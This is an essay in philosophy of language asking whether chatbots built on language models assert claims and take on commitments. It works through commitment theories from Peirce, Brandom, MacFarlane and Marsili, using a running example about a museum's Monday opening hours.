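# Whether language models undertake commitments when they make claims

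## What an assertion is and how a chatbot produces an answer

To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true. People do this when they give directions or testify in court, and others act on what they hear. Philosophers have long asked what a speaker does when asserting something, beyond uttering words. One family of answers goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked on the question around 1900. On this view, the speaker takes on a commitment, which is an obligation to defend the claim, act in line with it, or withdraw it.

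Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer factual questions for millions of people in sentences that look like assertions. A chatbot is a program that converses in writing or speech. Current ones run on a language model, a very large network of numbers trained to continue text. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's replies are assertions, and about whether anyone or anything takes on a commitment when a chatbot replies.

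### Sentence, proposition, assertion

The sentence "The museum is open on Mondays" is a string of English words. The proposition is what those words mean. It is true or false, and a German sentence can express the same one. An assertion is something a speaker does with a sentence. Peirce, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes, noted that people can affirm, deny, doubt, wish for or ask about the same proposition. The German logician Gottlob Frege saw that the words can even occur inside an assertion without the speaker asserting them. Someone who says "If the museum is open on Mondays, we can go after lunch" asserts the whole conditional without asserting that the museum is open on Mondays.

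A person can also speak a complete sentence without asserting anything. MacFarlane (2011), in *What Is Assertion*, observes that someone who utters "Bill will close the window" might be asserting that he will, asking him to do it, or practising English pronunciation. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use a case like that of a sound engineer who says "The museum is open on Mondays" only to test a microphone. The engineer may understand the sentence and even believe it, so understanding and belief together are not enough for assertion. Similarly, when a script has an actor announce that the museum is open on Mondays, only his character asserts it, and nobody who finds the doors locked has grounds to complain about the actor.

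The engineer and the actor could assert the proposition but happen not to be doing so, whereas a parrot that has picked up the sentence from a museum guard cannot, on the usual view of parrots, assert it at all. Williams and Bayne also consider ants whose tracks happen to spell out a sentence in the sand, though the ants do not even intend to produce speech.

Sceptics tend to compare chatbots to the parrot, but chatbots can also be somewhat like the actor. If a user asks for a short story, a chatbot may output the museum sentence as a line of fiction, and a reader who plans a trip around it has misread the story. Williams and Bayne point out that people who worry about chatbots "hallucinating", or presenting falsehoods as fact, already assume that some outputs present things as fact and others do not. This is a fair point about how people sort the outputs, but it leaves open whether anything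 a chatbot does justifies the distinction.

### Four families of theory

What turns the uttering of a sentence into an assertion? Philosophers have given four main kinds of answer.

The first family defines assertion by a norm. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that one must assert something only if one knows it, and rivals have replaced knowledge with truth or good justification. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, though a bad one, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an act is an assertion if the rule applies to it. The second family defines it by its effect on the conversation. In the model of the American philosopher Robert Stalnaker, an assertion that the others accept adds its proposition to the common ground, the propositions that everyone present takes for granted during the conversation. Once two friends accept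 that the museum is open on Mondays, for example, they can move on to discussing lunch. Stalnaker's model doesn't distinguish assertion on its own, since a supposition made for the sake of argument enters the common ground in the same way. The third family defines assertion as the expression of a belief, usually with the intention that the hearer come to share it.

Commitment theories, the fourth family, define assertion by the responsibilities the speaker takes on. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, distinguishes two things that writers often treat as one under the word "commitment". The first is accountability: if the claim turns out false, other people may criticise the speaker, whose reputation as an informant may suffer. The second is discursive responsibility, the duty to answer legitimate challenges or else withdraw the claim. For example, someone who says "I guess the museum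 is open on Mondays" can simply answer no when asked "Do you really know that?", but someone who says flatly that the museum is open cannot dismiss the question so easily. The best-known versions of the theory, by Robert Brandom and by MacFarlane, build on this idea of answering challenges.

The fourth family of theories is attractive for machines because each of the others raises a difficulty. The attitude theories make the answer for chatbots depend on whether a language model has beliefs and intentions, which is disputed. The conversational theories require less, but on the usual reading a speaker must still keep track of what the other participants accept, and Williams and Bayne list this as one reason critics deny that chatbots assert. The knowledge norm also requires belief, because on most accounts a person must believe something to know it. A bare truth norm would avoid that requirement,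 but it offers little to examine beyond whether the sentence was true.

Commitment, by contrast, is a relation between people. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) explains it through the norms of a social practice rather than as a mental state, an attitude or a practical disposition. Peirce's favourite example was the affidavit, a statement signed before a notary. If the statement is false, the signer faces penalties unless he has a sufficient excuse. The act and the institution create this liability, whatever he felt while signing. If ordinary assertion works this way, we can at least ask whether a chatbot is in the signer's position without first settling whether it has mental states.

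The theory also identifies behaviour that experimenters can measure. People expect adult speakers to defend what they have asserted, explain their reasons, avoid flatly contradicting themselves a moment later, and retract a claim that someone has shown to be unsupported. Williams and Bayne judged in 2024 that advanced chatbots, while far from perfect, met all these expectations to an impressive degree.

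There are two reasons for caution. First, some commitment theories still require a mental state. In Shapiro's first formulation of Peirce's view, the speaker *intentionally* incurs the liability, and a critic can reasonably ask whether a language model intends anything. Second, Shapiro distinguishes commitments from dispositions. A commitment is a status rather than a pattern of behaviour. A man who has promised to repay a loan owes the money even if he never repays any of it. Conversely, a chatbot could produce reasons and retractions without being committed to anything. Measurements of what chatbots do are therefore relevant to whether they undertake commitments, but don't settle it.

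### How a chatbot produces a reply

Everything a chatbot outputs comes from a neural network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain such networks through an invented credit-scoring program. Units called neurons each apply a mathematical function to a list of numbers and pass the result to the next layer. Each connection between units has a weight that sets how much one unit's output counts in the next unit's input. The program has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. To train it, the programmers feed in an old case, compare the program's output with the score a human assessor gave, and have the software adjust the weights slightly in ways that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over millions of cases. Cappelen and Dever note that, with other training data, the same starting program might have ended up assessing people's political affiliation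 instead.

A language model comes out of the same kind of procedure on a vastly larger scale, with text as the material. Software first cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into numbers. Given the tokens so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

*p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. If that probability was one half, the error is about 0.7; if it was one in a hundred, the error is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make large errors rarer. After an enormous amount of text, the weights reflect a great deal about grammar, how people write, and the world they write about.

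To produce a reply, the software runs the network on the text so far, picks one token according to the network's probabilities, and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

Suppose that, after a question about Monday opening, the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. If the software draws at random in these proportions, then of ten people who ask the question in the same words, about seven will get a yes and three a no. The network computes the rest of the reply from text that includes this first word, so the rest will usually fit it, whether it was "Yes" or "No".

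A network with only this first training continues text in whatever direction is likely. It may follow a question with five more questions, as a page of exam questions would. So companies train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, until it reliably gives helpful answers in the consistent manner of a polite, well-informed assistant. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne report, hold that the basic network's outputs may function merely to be probable, while the right further training can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. If so, the museum sentence on the screen has a function that the parrot's sentence lacks. But a thermometer reading has such a function too, and few people would call it an assertion.

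The *model* is the trained network, with its weights fixed. A *session* is one conversation, from the first message to the last, with its own text record. An *instance* is one running copy of the model, tied to a single session. A company may run many instances of one model at once, all sharing the same weights. Ordinarily, no instance receives the text of another's conversation.

The *context window* is the text that a model can take into account when it produces its next words. It usually holds the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the software has added, such as a web page found by a search. Conversation does not change the model's weights, so the network keeps nothing from a session after it ends. A chatbot can refer to something said earlier only because the software supplies the earlier text again at every turn. When a conversation outgrows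 the window, the software has to drop or condense the oldest part. Some products add *stored memory*, in which the software saves notes or old conversations outside the model and places some of that text in the context window of a later session. A company may also train a future version on conversations, but that changes the weights of a different model, which will have no record of the conversations to consult.

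### A question about a museum

In a simple example, a user asks a chatbot on a Saturday whether a certain museum opens on Mondays. The chatbot replies that it does. When the user asks how it knows, it refers to the museum's published opening hours. The user then objects that a friend went last Monday and found the doors locked. On Sunday the user opens a new session and wants to continue the discussion where it left off.

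The case would not be puzzling if the chatbot were a clerk at the tourist office. He would have made an assertion, he would owe the user an answer or a correction, and he would still be the same person on Sunday. Each of these points is open to question for the chatbot.

- When the user asks how it knows, must the chatbot give reasons? And would any plausible reasons do, or only the ones that actually led to the "yes"? The first answer may have come from a web page in the context window or from the weights alone, and the network produces its explanation afterwards, by the same process that produced the answer.
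- When the user reports the locked doors, must the chatbot withdraw the claim, or may it stand by the published hours? The friend may have gone on a public holiday.
- If the chatbot suggests a Monday visit later in the same session, must that fit what it has output before? The answer could depend on how firmly the first reply put the matter, since "it should be open" promises less than "it is open".
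- Who, if anyone, is bound on Sunday? The new instance runs on the same weights as Saturday's and, without stored memory, has no record of the exchange. The company that runs the chatbot is still there, though no one who works for it ever claimed that the museum opens on Mondays.

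## Assertion as commitment in Brandom, MacFarlane and others

In *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, Ball uses retraction to argue that assertions create commitments. Suppose a clerk at a tourist office tells a visitor on Saturday that the museum is open on Mondays, then retracts the claim on Sunday. The act of asserting is over by then and he cannot undo it, so the retraction must cancel something else, a state that began with the assertion and lasted until Sunday. Ball takes this state to be a commitment to the truth of the claim.

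The argument makes it hard to deny that assertions have lasting effects, but it doesn't establish what those effects are. A follower of Stalnaker could answer that the clerk merely removed a proposition from the common ground. Commitment theorists have to explain what the clerk owed between Saturday and Sunday, and their explanations differ.

### Penalties and lists

For Peirce, the clerk was liable to a penalty. In most conversations there is no notary and the penalty is informal. Shapiro reports Peirce's view that someone whose assertion is untrue loses part of his reputation for truthfulness. Liability alone doesn't distinguish assertions from other acts, since someone who bets that the museum is open on Mondays also loses something if it is closed. Peirce recognized this, and held that the bettor wants the other party to take the opposite risk, while the asserter wants to give people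 a reason to believe him.

Penalties for error also don't explain why speakers owe reasons for what they assert. Shapiro imagines a detective who says he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. If someone asks him for evidence against Smith, he can reply "Just wait and you'll see", and it isn't clear that he has failed in any duty. If he had flatly asserted that Smith is guilty, the same reply would look like an evasion.

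Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, developed his account of commitment while studying argument. In *Fallacies* (1970) he described formal dialogues in which each participant has a *commitment store*, a list of the statements that count as his. A participant adds a statement to the list by making it and removes it by withdrawing it. The list need not match what he believes. A commitment in this sense is just an entry on a list, together with rules about what the participants may do while the entry is there. Brandom's theory also has a list, but adds a second status alongside commitment.

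### Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons

Brandom set out his theory in the article "Asserting" (1983) and, at much greater length, in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which assertion is the basic move. Each player has commitments and entitlements, and can have one without the other. If the clerk guessed the Monday hours but stated them without hedging, he is committed to a claim he isn't entitled to. A visitor who has only listened may be entitled to the claim, on the clerk's word, without being committed to it.

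A speaker who asserts something takes on the responsibility to justify it if challenged. He also gives hearers the authority to repeat the claim and refer challengers back to him. In Brandom's theory, as Shapiro explains it, neither the responsibility nor the authority makes sense without the other. Suppose a clerk tells a visitor something about Monday, and the visitor repeats it to a companion who doubts it. The visitor can reply, "The clerk told me", but this is a defence only if the clerk has a duty to justify the claim.

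Commitments also bring other commitments with them. Labinaz, in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family*, sets out three relations between claims on which the game depends:

- **Commitment-preserving.** Whoever is committed to one claim is also committed to the other. Someone who says that Milan is to the east of Turin is committed to Turin's being to the west of Milan.
- **Entitlement-preserving.** Whoever is entitled to one claim is also entitled to the other. If I may claim that this match is dry and well made, I may claim that it will light when struck.
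- **Incompatible.** Commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to the other. Someone who is committed to there being a red pen on the wooden table in the kitchen cannot be entitled to claim that the kitchen has no wooden table.

The inference about Milan is good because of what "east" and "west" mean, not because of its logical form. Brandom thinks that all conceptual content comes from inferential relations of this kind.

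Nobody could talk for long if speakers had to prove everything first, so in Brandom's account people treat a speaker as entitled to his claim until someone challenges it. Only an incompatible assertion counts as a challenge, and the person making it must have an equal initial claim to entitlement. The speaker can respond by deriving his claim from other claims, relying on his own observation, or deferring to someone who told him. He can also show that the challenger lacks entitlement, or withdraw his claim. He doesn't have to prove the challenger wrong, so two people can each give their reasons and go on disagreeing.

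By this standard, "How do you know?" is not a challenge. Marsili finds the standard too restrictive, because the question creates a clearer expectation of a reply than a flat denial does. Michael Rescorla, whom Shapiro discusses, goes further and counts any request for justification as an appropriate challenge.

The choice matters for an objection Ball raises. A birdwatcher says that there is a goldfinch in the yard. Someone challenges her, and she says that she can see it. If he challenges that too, she may have nothing further to offer, though she is surely entitled to what she said. Ball concludes that entitlement comes from knowledge rather than from further assertions. But Brandom lets her rely on her authority as an observer, and someone who only keeps asking "How do you know?" hasn't challenged her in Brandom's sense. The regress is a bigger threat to a rule that counts every request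 for reasons as a challenge.

Ball also doubts that assertions license others to repeat them. Suppose the clerk lied, and the visitor passes the lie on to his companion. She may rebuke the visitor, and he can plead that the clerk misled him, but needing an excuse implies that he did something wrong. An interpreter who translated the clerk's words would need no excuse, because the interpreter asserted nothing. Ball grants that Brandom can partly answer this, since Brandom says that an assertion can entitle others only if the speaker is entitled to it. On that view, the visitor only seemed to be entitled to repeat the claim. This answer seems workable to me, but it has a drawback, since even a careful hearer can then be wrong about whether he has permission to repeat something.

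Brandom also distinguishes between attributing, acknowledging and undertaking a commitment. To attribute a commitment is to count it as someone's. To acknowledge a commitment is to accept it as your own. To undertake a commitment, in the definition that Labinaz quotes, is to do something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to you. Suppose the clerk says that all city-run museums close on Mondays, unaware that the city took over this museum last year. He has undertaken a commitment to this museum's being closed on Mondays. A visitor who has read about the takeover will attribute that commitment to him, while the clerk himself would deny it. The definition refers to what is *appropriate*, so the clerk's commitments don't depend simply on what his audience thinks.

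It is less clear what kind of thing a commitment is. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the comparison can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. One difference is that, under a coherent set of rules, I am permitted to do whatever I am obliged to do, whereas the clerk who guessed is committed to a claim without being entitled to it. Shapiro adds that commitments a speaker doesn't know he has need not come with any duty to answer challenges, though they do limit what else he is entitled to say. So being committed to a claim requires less than being obliged to defend it, and only asserting the claim reliably brings that obligation.

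### A score for the museum conversation

Brandom writes in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning* that the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute and acknowledge. He calls the running record of these a score, an idea he borrowed from David Lewis. For Lewis, a conversation has one score, as a baseball game does, but Brandom has every participant keep a separate score for everybody, including themselves.

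According to Labinaz, when a speaker asserts something, the scorekeeper first adds the claim to his commitments, along with whatever follows from it and his other commitments. Next she checks whether the new commitment removes any of his entitlements. She then adds the claims to which his existing entitlements now entitle him. Finally, she assesses whether he is entitled to the new claim by looking for good inferences to it from claims he is already committed and entitled to.

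The table below applies this to the clerk and the visitor. It uses five claims:

- *open*: the museum is open on Mondays
- *listed*: the published hours include Monday
- *locked*: a friend found the doors locked last Monday
- *closed*: the museum is closed on Mondays
- *holiday*: last Monday was a public holiday

This is the score a woman waiting behind the visitor might keep if she knew nothing about the museum. She counts "How do you know?" as a challenge. Rows 5a to 5c are alternative ways the clerk might continue after row 4.

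| Move | Clerk is committed to | Clerk is entitled to | Visitor is committed to | Visitor is entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clerk: "It's open on Mondays." | *open* | *open*, by default | nothing | *open*, on the clerk's word |
| 2. Visitor: "How do you know?" | *open* | *open* is in question | nothing | *open* is in question |
| 3. Clerk: "Monday is in the published hours." | *open*, *listed* | *listed*, by default; *open*, because of *listed* | nothing | *open* and *listed*, on the clerk's word |
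| 4. Visitor: "A friend found the doors locked last Monday. It's closed on Mondays." | *open*, *listed* | *listed*; *locked*, on the visitor's word; *open* is in question | *locked*, *closed* | *listed*; *locked*, on the friend's word; *closed* is in question |
| 5a. Clerk: "Then I take it back." | *listed* | *listed*; *locked* and *closed*, on the visitor's word | *locked*, *closed* | *listed*, *locked*, *closed* |
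| 5b. Clerk: "Last Monday was a public holiday." | *open*, *listed*, *holiday* | *open*, *listed*, *holiday*, *locked* | *locked*, *closed* | *listed*, *locked*, *holiday*; no longer *closed* |
| 5c. Clerk, some minutes later: "Keep Monday for the old town. The museum is closed then." | *open*, *listed*, *closed* | *listed*, *locked*; neither *open* nor *closed* | *locked*, *closed* | *listed*, *locked*; *closed*, but not on the clerk's word |

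Other people would keep a different score. After row 4, the visitor probably credits himself with entitlement to *closed* and denies the clerk entitlement to *open*, while the clerk does the reverse. If the woman in the queue remembered the public holiday, she would have sided with the clerk before he replied.

Row 4 also shows how a hearer can lose a licence through his own assertion. The visitor could repeat *open* on the clerk's authority until he asserted *closed*, which committed him to a claim that rules out *open*. He could regain the licence by withdrawing *closed*. In row 5b, the clerk has removed the visitor's ground for *closed* by explaining away the locked doors, but the visitor stays committed to it until he takes it back.

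In row 5c, the clerk is committed to two claims that can't both be true. Brandom's definition of incompatibility allows this, because commitment to one claim rules out only *entitlement* to the other, not commitment to it. Similarly, a man who promises one friend that he'll be in Paris at noon and another that he'll be in Rome at noon has made two promises, even though he will break at least one. The clerk's second remark is open to criticism because the first still binds him. If he had said "I was wrong earlier, it's closed", he would have retracted the first claim and removed the clash.

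So a speaker can break a commitment by contradicting himself, and the contradiction is no reason to think he never had one. It doesn't show that he had one either, since a parrot that has learned both sentences will also contradict itself, and nobody keeps score of what a parrot says. There must also be some limit to how inconsistent a speaker can be before people stop keeping score. If the clerk said "open" and "closed" at random all day, people would start treating his remarks as noise, but a few contradictions wouldn't have that effect.

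Brandom calls his model of assertion an artificial idealisation, and the table simplifies real conversation. Labinaz argues that the model can't distinguish guesses and hedged claims from flat assertions, which matters because people often hedge.

### MacFarlane's three duties

MacFarlane put the commitments of an asserter in terms of what the asserter has to do. In "Making Sense of Relative Truth" (2005) he named three duties:

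- to withdraw the claim if someone shows that it is untrue
- to justify the claim if someone appropriately challenges it
- to bear responsibility if someone else acts on the claim, or reasons from it, and it proves untrue

Different events trigger these duties. When the visitor reports the locked doors, the clerk must justify his claim at once. He doesn't have to withdraw it yet, because one locked Monday may not show that the museum is always closed on Mondays. He becomes responsible for the visitor's reliance on him only if the visitor takes a taxi across town on Monday and finds the museum shut. Even then, he may owe an apology and lose some credibility rather than have to pay the fare. Shapiro makes this distinction in discussing Peirce. A guarantor of goods promises to compensate the buyer, but the penalty for a false assertion need not include compensation.

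MacFarlane doubted whether every asserter has a duty to justify the claim. He suspected that philosophers generalise from the seminar room, where people are supposed to defend what they say. He imagined a speaker who admits that the other side has given very good reasons against his claim and that he has no answer, but adds "I continue to stand by my claim". We would surely still treat him as having asserted it.

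Brandom allows for such speakers and calls their claims *bare assertions*, in which someone takes on the duty to justify a claim and then disavows it. He thinks people can do this occasionally but not as a rule, because hearers could then no longer pass challenges back to speakers, and assertions would confer no authority. Fernando Rudy Hiller, whose objection Shapiro reports, denies that anyone can take on a duty and disavow it at the same time. Suppose an employee warns a colleague that the company will soon lay people off, but apologises and refuses to say any more about it. Rudy Hiller compares this to promising to do something if one feels like it when the time comes, which is not a promise. Shapiro answers that someone who promises has to present himself as intending to do the thing, which the added condition undoes, whereas someone who asserts has the duty to justify his claim even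 if he doesn't present himself as taking it on.

I find Shapiro's answer convincing for the employee, whose colleague could fairly complain if the rumour turned out to have no basis. But the complaint would be about the baseless claim, not the silence, so the case supports a duty to have reasons more strongly than a duty to give them. The duty to withdraw is harder to avoid. If the clerk said "Yes, I see that it's false, and I stand by it", the visitor would wonder whether the clerk understood the word "false".

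In "What Is Assertion?" (2011), MacFarlane contrasted "upstream" norms, which concern the conditions for making an assertion, with "downstream" norms, which apply once someone has made it. The knowledge norm is upstream, and his own duties are downstream. Ball thinks the contrast is at best one of emphasis, and he combines the two kinds of norm. On his account, someone who commits himself to something incurs an obligation to ensure it. A person who promises to bake a cake can ensure the result by baking it, but a person who asserts a proposition usually can't make it true, so he has to ensure its truth by knowing it. A clerk who guessed the hours correctly has therefore failed in his obligation, even though nobody will ever have cause to complain. Under MacFarlane's three duties, the clerk would have a problem only if someone asked how he knew.

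### Accountability and discursive responsibility

Marsili supports his division between accountability and discursive responsibility with cases in which a speaker has only one of them.

A speaker can be accountable for a suggestion without being responsible for defending it. In one case, a man at a dinner with colleagues says of two who are absent, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." If someone asks how he knows, he can say that he was only guessing. But if he never invited one of them and begged the other to stay at the office and finish his paperwork, the others can rightly blame him when they find out. The opposite happens when someone agrees, in the spirit of Jonathan Swift's satire, to argue that eating children is commendable. His opponents can demand and expect reasons for each claim, but they can't blame him for saying something false. Competitive debaters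 are often in this position.

The dinner case also explains why a threat of blame doesn't amount to a duty to give reasons. Someone who fears for his reputation has an incentive to defend what he said, but that incentive doesn't give other people a right to a defence.

The two duties still hold in some cases that seem to be exceptions. It would be strange to ask "How do you know?" of someone who says "I am uttering a sentence", but Marsili calls this challenge redundant, because the conversation has already settled the answer. He distinguishes it from an illegitimate challenge, such as asking "Is that true?" about the order "Eat the damn cake!", where the speaker has no claim to defend. At a funeral, good manners rule out interrupting a eulogy to ask whether the speaker really loved the deceased, although the challenge would otherwise be legitimate.

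We excuse Galileo for declaring under threat that the Sun goes round the Earth, but he needed an excuse only because he was accountable for what he said. Marsili holds that speakers are accountable even when they are unlikely to be caught, because others would be entitled to criticise them if they learned who they were. This applies to a man who lies in a prank call from a phone box, certain that nobody will ever find him, and to people who post anonymously online, who are often nearly as safe. Listeners have less reason to trust such speakers, though, because a speaker who risks nothing lacks one of the usual motives for getting things right.

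Marsili leaves the duty to be consistent out of his definition, although he accepts that asserters seem to have it. He thinks it would already be improper for anyone with both components of the commitment to contradict himself, so a further clause would change nothing.

### Pagin's objection

Peter Pagin argued in "Is Assertion Social?" (2004) that commitment can't define assertion. If to assert is just to take on certain commitments, then a speaker should be able to assert something by declaring that he takes them on, just as saying "I hereby promise" makes a promise. Marsili illustrates the objection with someone who says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." The speaker has agreed to defend the proposition and to accept criticism if it is false, but in Pagin's view he has not claimed that Socrates never existed. Pagin also adapts the objection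 to Brandom's account, using a speaker who authorises others to make a claim and undertakes to justify it.

Defenders of commitment theories have replied in four ways.

MacFarlane and Manuel García-Carpintero disagree with Pagin about this case. They hold that someone who makes such a declaration does assert the proposition, though in a roundabout way. The disagreement depends largely on how one hears an odd sentence that people almost never say.

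Another reply accepts the verdict but adds a condition about the words used. The speaker must take on the commitment by uttering a sentence that itself expresses the proposition. John Searle and William Alston had such a condition. It also prevents a different problem. Commitments extend to whatever follows from a claim, so a definition without the condition would count the clerk as asserting every consequence of what he says. Pagin can adapt his example, for instance by having the speaker utter the sentence separately, next to the declaration. Shapiro mentions a further condition that would rule this out, which is that the effect must not depend on the sentence being part of a more complex utterance.

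Shapiro's own reply is that the declaration doesn't bring about what the speaker declares. He imagines a spokesperson who signs a contract to defend the claim that a rumour about a client is false. The contract adds that readers may cite it if anyone challenges them for repeating that claim. Shapiro thinks a reader who cited the contract would arguably not have met the challenge, though a reader who cited the spokesperson's plain assertion would have. People can take on a duty by announcing that they do, but it is less obvious that they can make themselves a source for others in the same way.

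Marsili accepts most of the objection and changes the definition. On his *mixed definition*, a speaker asserts a proposition when, by uttering an expression with that content, they present it as true and take on both parts of the commitment. Presenting a proposition as true is an act that is correct only if the world is as the proposition describes it. The declaration about Socrates doesn't meet this condition, because even if Socrates existed, the speaker has still committed himself and so has got nothing wrong. He could even add "and Socrates did exist" without contradicting himself. A guess does present a proposition as true, but it isn't an assertion, because the guesser isn't obliged to give the answers that an asserter is.

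Shapiro thinks Brandom's theory already contains the link to truth. When the visitor defends himself by saying "The clerk told me", he has to represent the clerk as having told the truth. If he added "but it wasn't true", he would undo the defence. So when the clerk licenses people to cite him, he also licenses them to treat what he said as true. If this is right, Marsili's extra condition makes explicit something Brandom's account of authority implies, but a theory built on liability alone would still need that condition.

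Whichever reply one prefers, Pagin's example is a commitment without an assertion, so commitment could still be necessary for assertion even if it isn't sufficient. Someone who agrees to answer for a claim has not asserted it merely by agreeing.

### What a speaker must be able to do

A speaker can fail to meet a commitment he has, but it would be odd to say he has duties if he could never perform any of them. The versions of the theory require quite different abilities, so whether a language model undertakes commitments may depend on the version.

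- **Peirce:** The speaker must be able to take on a liability intentionally and to intend that others get a reason to believe him. He must also have something to lose, such as a reputation.
- **Hamblin:** There must be a record of the speaker's statements, and he must be able to add to it and withdraw entries from it. He need not believe anything on the list.
- **Brandom:** The speaker must be able to give reasons, rely on observation or name a source, and he must be able to withdraw. He has to recognise what follows from his claims and what is incompatible with them, at least often enough to play the game. He also keeps score of other people's commitments.
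- **MacFarlane:** The speaker must be able to recognise when someone has shown a claim to be untrue, and withdraw it. He must be able to answer appropriate challenges, if that duty is really general. He must also be someone whom people can hold responsible when they have relied on him.
- **Ball:** The speaker must be able to know things, because he meets his obligation only by knowing what he asserts.
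- **Marsili:** The speaker must be able to utter an expression with a definite content and present it as true. People must be entitled to criticise him if it is false, even if they can't find him, and he must be able to show that it is true when someone legitimately asks.

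## Whether a commitment account lets a machine assert without a mind

Neither Hamblin's commitment store nor Brandom's score records what a speaker believes. If assertion consists only of entries in such records, a machine might be able to assert things without having a mind.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give one reason to use Brandom's theory to understand language models: its followers can stay neutral about whether models have mental content. Paul Grice, by contrast, explained meaning through speakers' intentions, which John Searle thought depend on consciousness. But Arai and Tsugawa are discussing what a model's words mean, and words can have meaning without anyone asserting them, as when a sound engineer speaks a sentence to test a microphone.

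### The argument

A defender of machine assertion can argue as follows:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment.
2. Whether a speaker has taken on a commitment depends on how the participants in a practice may properly treat that speaker, and not on the speaker's inner states.
3. Users properly treat some of a chatbot's statements as committing the chatbot.
4. So chatbots assert some things, whether or not they have minds.

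Williams and Bayne use the name *thesis of chatbot assertion* for the claim that chatbots can assert and that current ones sometimes do. They report that few theorists have endorsed it.

The strongest version of the argument relies on a theory like Brandom's, since Peirce's speaker takes on liability intentionally. It also excludes replies that a user has requested as fiction. Most importantly, it needs the word "properly", because people can treat a thing as if it had made a commitment when it has not, as when they plead with a car to start. Brandom's definition of undertaking a commitment relies on the word "appropriate" in the same way.

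Pagin's declaration about Socrates seems to be a commitment without an assertion, which challenges the first premise. A defender can adopt Marsili's remedy and require that the speaker also present the proposition as true. This requirement needn't presuppose a mind. Butlin and Viebahn hold that further training can give a model the function of producing true sentences. If so, its outputs have something like the aim at truth that, as Williams and Bayne point out, many orthodox accounts attribute to assertions.

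The second premise draws support from how people hold each other to what they say. Suppose a clerk at a tourist office, while thinking about lunch, tells a visitor that the museum opens on Mondays. People would hold him to that just as if he had thought hard about it. But the clerk can think about museums when he wants to, so the case shows only that a speaker needs no particular thought at the moment of speaking. That is a much weaker claim than that a speaker needs no thoughts at all.

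Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973, in a passage that Williams and Bayne quote. After describing a machine that "made assertions", he said the phrase needed heavy scare quotes because asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what you believe. Asserting a claim doesn't require believing it, since liars assert what they don't believe, but lying still requires the ability to have beliefs.

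### Software agents

Computer scientists faced a practical version of this problem in the 1990s when they were building software agents, programs that act on someone's behalf and exchange messages with other programs. One company's agent might order machine parts from another's, for example. Such agents need a shared language, and whoever writes its standard has to define what each type of message means.

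The earlier definitions mostly relied on the agents' beliefs and intentions. Under such a definition, a seller's agent may send the message that a part is in stock only if it believes this. In *Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1998) observed that such languages had been in use for years, yet agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, could not communicate with each other. He proposed that designers shift their attention from the representations inside each agent to the social interaction between agents. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives the main objection to the older approach, which is that different people build agents differently, so there is no uniform way to determine what an agent believes or intends.

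On the social approach, the seller's message creates a commitment to the buyer that the part is in stock. Anyone with the message record and access to the warehouse can check whether the seller made the commitment and whether the part is there. The rules also state when an agent may revoke the commitment.

This precedent shows that a practice can run on public commitments between participants whose beliefs nobody can identify, but it supports the conclusion about chatbots less than it might seem to. Singh objected that people who write and enforce a standard can't work with beliefs they can't check, which doesn't imply that human assertion has nothing to do with belief. The commitments also exist because the designers stipulated them. A ten-line program that reports stock levels could have the same commitments, and if they are enough for assertion, a chatbot asserts only in the same sense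 as that program.

Cappelen and Dever might not mind this. In a passage that Williams and Bayne quote, they suggest that current theories of assertion are "parochial" and "too anthropocentric", and predict that theorists who abstract from the human case will find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems. Williams and Bayne are doubtful. Someone would have to work out the more abstract theory and then show that it is better than existing ones by criteria both sides accept, and Cappelen and Dever attempt neither. Singh's commitments show that the first task is feasible for a narrow purpose. The second is harder because it isn't obvious where the abstraction should stop, and a notion of assertion that leaves out beliefs, reasons and withdrawal will also fit a fuel gauge.

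### What separates a chatbot from a talking clock

A defender can distinguish chatbots from fuel gauges by pointing out that chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements when users challenge them. Williams and Bayne claim that this behaviour makes the initial case for counting chatbots as asserters much stronger than the case for thermometers, clocks or recorded messages, but they do not infer from it that chatbots are asserters.

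Leighton gives an example in *Do LLMs Speak?* A user asks what Paris is known for, and the model lists landmarks such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that he meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat. The user and the model have repaired a misunderstanding, which is a large part of what people use language for.

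Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for the limits of such behaviour in one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad read the answer as a set of commitments, pressed the model to use more morally loaded words, and then stipulated an empirical finding that conflicted with one of the answer's optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but, in Muhammad's judgement, it did "not cleanly own withdrawals". One answer from one model is very little evidence, but it suggests checking whether a chatbot says which of its claims it is giving up.

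Users ask chatbots for their reasons and remind them of earlier claims, and they get relevant replies. The owner of a talking clock won't do either, though he may say the clock was wrong if it runs slow and he misses a train.

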